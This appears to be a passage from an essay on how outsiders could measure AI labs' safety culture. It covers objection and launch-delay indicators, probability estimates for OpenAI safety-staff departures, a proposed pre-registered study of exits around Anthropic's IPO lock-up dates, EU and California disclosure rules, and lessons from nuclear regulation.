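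A lab could check whether objecting hurts people's careers by comparing the next two years of everyone who formally asked for a delay with those of colleagues who did not ask but had the same job, length of service and performance ratings. If 12 of 40 such colleagues were promoted but only 6 of 40 objectors were, that would look like punishment, but a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Most labs will have fewer than 40 objectors, so they would also need to review each case carefully.

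A count of objections is ambiguous on its own. If it falls from 40 a year to 5, the lab may have fixed its problems, or its staff may have learned to keep quiet.

### Launches, and a threshold to watch

For launches, the useful figure is the share of late tests that led to a delay. A lab that delays a launch for two of two late tests is following its norm, while one that does so for two of twenty mostly isn't, although both can announce two delays. This indicator can be gamed too, because a manager who expects credit for delays could announce an impossible launch date and then attribute the delay to safety.

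The length of testing is a less reliable indicator, because a test that took three people six weeks in 2024 might take an AI agent a weekend in 2026 and cover more ground. A better indicator is whether the lab skipped anything it would previously have checked, and who approved the omission.

The public may soon be able to observe part of one case. In the amended filing that Rijo describes, Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting it would trigger additional safety rules. Anyone can save the current policy, list what it requires at that threshold, and later check whether Anthropic kept, softened or redefined those requirements.

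Anthropic decides whether it has reached the threshold, so if it announces nothing for a long time, its progress may be slower or it may be interpreting the definition in its own favor. SaferAI's rating found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without explaining why, so it is worth keeping a copy of the earlier version.

### Fourteen out of thirty

Exit rates may seem more objective than surveys, but even a dramatic one can be hard to interpret. Take Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. If each of 30 people leaves independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least 14 leave is

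$$P(X\ge 14)=\sum_{k=14}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{30-k}$$

When $p$ is 13%, this comes to about 1 in 137,000. When $p$ is 33%, it is about 8%, which is unusual but not enough to support a theory.

In SignalFire's data, OpenAI lost about 18% of its staff a year, or roughly 12.5% over the eight months that the estimate covers. In Kim's study, 34% of employees left within a year of a larger company buying their start-up. So the safety staff left far more often than OpenAI's employees in general, but not so much more often than employees of acquired start-ups.

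To learn whether safety staff left unusually fast, a researcher would compare their departure rate with the company-wide rate. To learn whether their caution drove them out, the researcher would want to compare them with a non-safety team whose leaders had also just resigned and whose project the company had also closed. But if OpenAI closed the safety project because it wanted the resources for products, the upheaval was itself an effect of financial pressure, and the second comparison would hide that effect.

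The part-year period is also a problem because Kim's 34% covers twelve months. If those people left at an even pace, about 24% had gone after eight months, which would lower the chance of 14 or more departures from 8% to 0.6%. But departures after a takeover probably come early, so the fair figure is somewhere between 0.6% and 8%.

Kokotajlo's estimate may also be inexact. Goldman identifies eleven people who left, including Kokotajlo and the two heads of the Superalignment team. If they were the only departures from a group of 30, the chance of at least that many people leaving would be about 1 in 1,100 at the company-wide rate of 13%, but 40% at the 33% rate. Even with only these eleven departures, the company-wide rate is therefore an unlikely explanation.

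People's decisions to leave also influence one another. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the departures were not "like a coordinated thing", but people who decide separately can still react to the same event, such as both their bosses resigning in one week. The next table gives the chance of at least 14 departures if the 30 people are instead split into groups that each leave or stay together.

| How people leave | Chance at a 13% rate | Chance at a 33% rate |
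|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 137,000 | 8% |
| In groups of three | 1 in 189 | 21% |
| In groups of five | 1 in 31 | 31% |

Although people don't leave in such neat groups, the calculation shows that the figure of 1 in 137,000 deserves little trust. The loss still looks unusual for OpenAI, but it is much weaker evidence about why people left. Also, a reporter was counting this team because people were visibly leaving it.

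### A study of Anthropic's lock-up

A stronger test would be to predict departures before they happen. The predictions could use the dates in Anthropic's lock-up agreement, which stops insiders from selling shares straight after the listing, because no individual employee chose those dates.

There is no single date on which it ends. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists further releases 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the dates and amounts from the final version:

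| Date | Shares that may become free to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | about 1.7 billion |

More share releases follow each earnings report over the next year. The one after the annual results is larger than the previous five combined, so a study would naturally focus on it. The first release was for staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders. The later totals overstate what employees can sell because they also include Class N shares, which Anthropic says belong mainly to strategic business partners.

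The study would test whether cautious employees who stayed for the money start to leave once they can sell their shares, and whether they leave faster than their less cautious colleagues.

A lock-up does not stop employees from resigning, however. Those who leave lose only their unvested shares, and shares vest on dates that depend on when each person joined. A researcher with access to Anthropic's records should therefore study resignations around both the lock-up dates and the vesting dates, to separate the effect of having cash from the effect of having no shares left to vest.

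Staff have had other chances to sell. Ben's Bites' *Sources*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a sale of employees' shares at a $350 billion valuation. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion worth, but employees sold less because they preferred to keep their shares. On the first day of trading, a tenth of the average employee's stake was worth about $4.4 million at the offer price. People who would resign as soon as they had a few million dollars may already have left.

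Anthropic might blur the dates further. *Anthropic may mandate employee stock sale plans post IPO* cites a report in *The Information* that the company was considering making all employees sell on preset schedules, though it was not known whether Anthropic had decided. Under such a rule, employees would receive their money in instalments, and any departures would be spread over months.

### Writing down the predictions

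The study would first need a list of cautious employees, made before anyone leaves. Inside the company, the list could come from the question about how long a delay each employee would accept, with an outside researcher holding the answers so that managers never saw them. An outsider without access to those answers would have to use a cruder measure, such as the public signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, and the test would be weaker.

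The researcher would then compare exit rates in the six months before and after the main release. Let $c$ be the exit rate of cautious staff and $o$ the rate of the others, with 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after. The figure to predict is

$$D=\big[(c_1-o_1)-(c_0-o_0)\big]_{\text{Anthropic}}-\big[(c_1-o_1)-(c_0-o_0)\big]_{\text{comparison}}$$

Subtracting the earlier gap removes any lasting difference between the two groups, and subtracting the comparison lab's figure removes the effect of anything that influenced cautious people everywhere, such as an alarming accident.

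Google DeepMind is probably the best comparison. Its staff are paid partly in Google shares that they can sell soon after receiving them, so nothing special happens to their finances on Anthropic's dates. The two labs are not completely separate, though, because Google owns about 14% of Anthropic. OpenAI resembles Anthropic more closely, but it dismissed three safety researchers in October, and its staff may be waiting for a listing of their own, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027. A careful researcher would compare Anthropic with both labs and be suspicious if the results differed. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, listed in June 2026 and could later provide a second test of the same prediction.

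These predictions would go into a public registry before the annual results, and ideally before the release on 15 December:

| Result after the release | Interpretation written down in advance |
|---|---|
| Cautious staff's exits rise more than other people's ($D$ clearly above zero) | Supports the claim that cautious people leave once they can afford to |
| Both groups' exits rise by the same amount | Money made leaving easier for everyone and hardly changed the mix |
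| Other people's exits rise more ($D$ clearly below zero) | Counts against the claim, and the cautious share goes up |
| Neither group's exits rise | Locked shares were not what kept people at Anthropic |

At SignalFire's rate, about 5.4% of Anthropic's staff would leave in six months. If a fifth of its 5,300 employees are cautious and the comparison lab is about the same size, the study would have a good chance of detecting a change only if $D$ were at least 4 or 5 percentage points. The exit rate among cautious employees would have to rise from 5.4% to nearly 10% while everyone else's stayed the same. The study could miss a smaller effect, though at a lab growing this fast, it would barely change the mix of staff.

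Two complications are hard to remove. People who planned to resign in 2026 may have waited for the listing, which would make the earlier period look unusually calm. A baseline starting in 2025 would help. The main release also follows an earnings report, and a bad report would lower the share price and perhaps everyone's morale in the same week. The shares had already fallen from $111.50 at the first trade to $88.30 by the end of the second day, according to MarketWatch.

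A clear result would concern only departures. Anthropic could pass this test perfectly and still become less cautious through hiring.

### What labs have to disclose

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to calling for the right evidence. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people actually use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

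These are examples, though, so a signatory can choose other evidence. Companies also send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish their survey results, so the AI Office may eventually be able to compare labs' staff surveys in a way the public cannot.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars labs from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large labs must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. This protection against punishment does not cover employees in other roles, such as a product engineer who refuses to ship a faulty build, or reports to independent evaluators such as METR.

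From 2027, the attorney general must report anonymised totals of these employees' disclosures each year. The totals could show whether employees use the law at all, but not which lab they work for. A rise could mean that employees have more to report or that more of them have heard of the law.

SB 53 also requires large labs to publish their safety frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking them. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. According to the SaferAI rating, nobody yet knows what legally counts as a violation. A company that fears the fine can avoid it by making fewer definite promises, which would make its framework a worse indicator.

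A stock market listing reveals less about a lab's staff than about its finances. American securities rules require a company to state how many people it employs, and to describe any staffing measures its managers focus on if these matter to investors. They do not require it to publish a turnover rate. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its filing to sound like a normal company. Readers who usually discount a lab's claims about safety may therefore have to assume that this filing understates Anthropic's commitment.

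As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its stated benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. Exit rates by seniority or the number of waived tests would fit well in that report, though Anthropic is not required to include them.

Outside raters can use only what companies publish. In SaferAI's December 2025 rating, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian AI company, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so companies could already have had much better frameworks.

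Changes between successive editions of a framework would be more informative than the scores, because a company has to decide to remove a commitment. Anthropic's 34% score dates from before February 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause training.

### How nuclear regulators do it

The nuclear power sector has tried for decades to assess safety culture from outside. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises operators to combine surveys with interviews, observation and document reviews, because each can reveal problems the others miss. For example, workers might say in a survey that they feel free to report faults, while maintenance records show that nobody repaired the last ten faults reported.

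The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. When they find a fault, they consider whether a weakness in the plant's culture contributed to it, such as a habit of making decisions without enough information. One such finding means little, but the NRC can ask for an assessment of the plant's whole safety culture if the same weakness contributes to many faults. The NRC also publishes how many safety complaints it receives about each site, whereas California's anonymised totals won't show how many concern each AI lab.

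An AI lab could adopt much of this. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic has agreed to admit could record each waived test and who approved it, and interview people who had asked for a delay. But they would have less to compare a lab against than a nuclear inspector, who has detailed technical rules and dozens of similar plants. There are only a handful of comparable AI companies, and their models change every few months.

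The NRC paid closer attention to culture after a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. A few months earlier, its staff had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001 because parts of the lid had cracked at similar reactors. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely to spare the owner expense.
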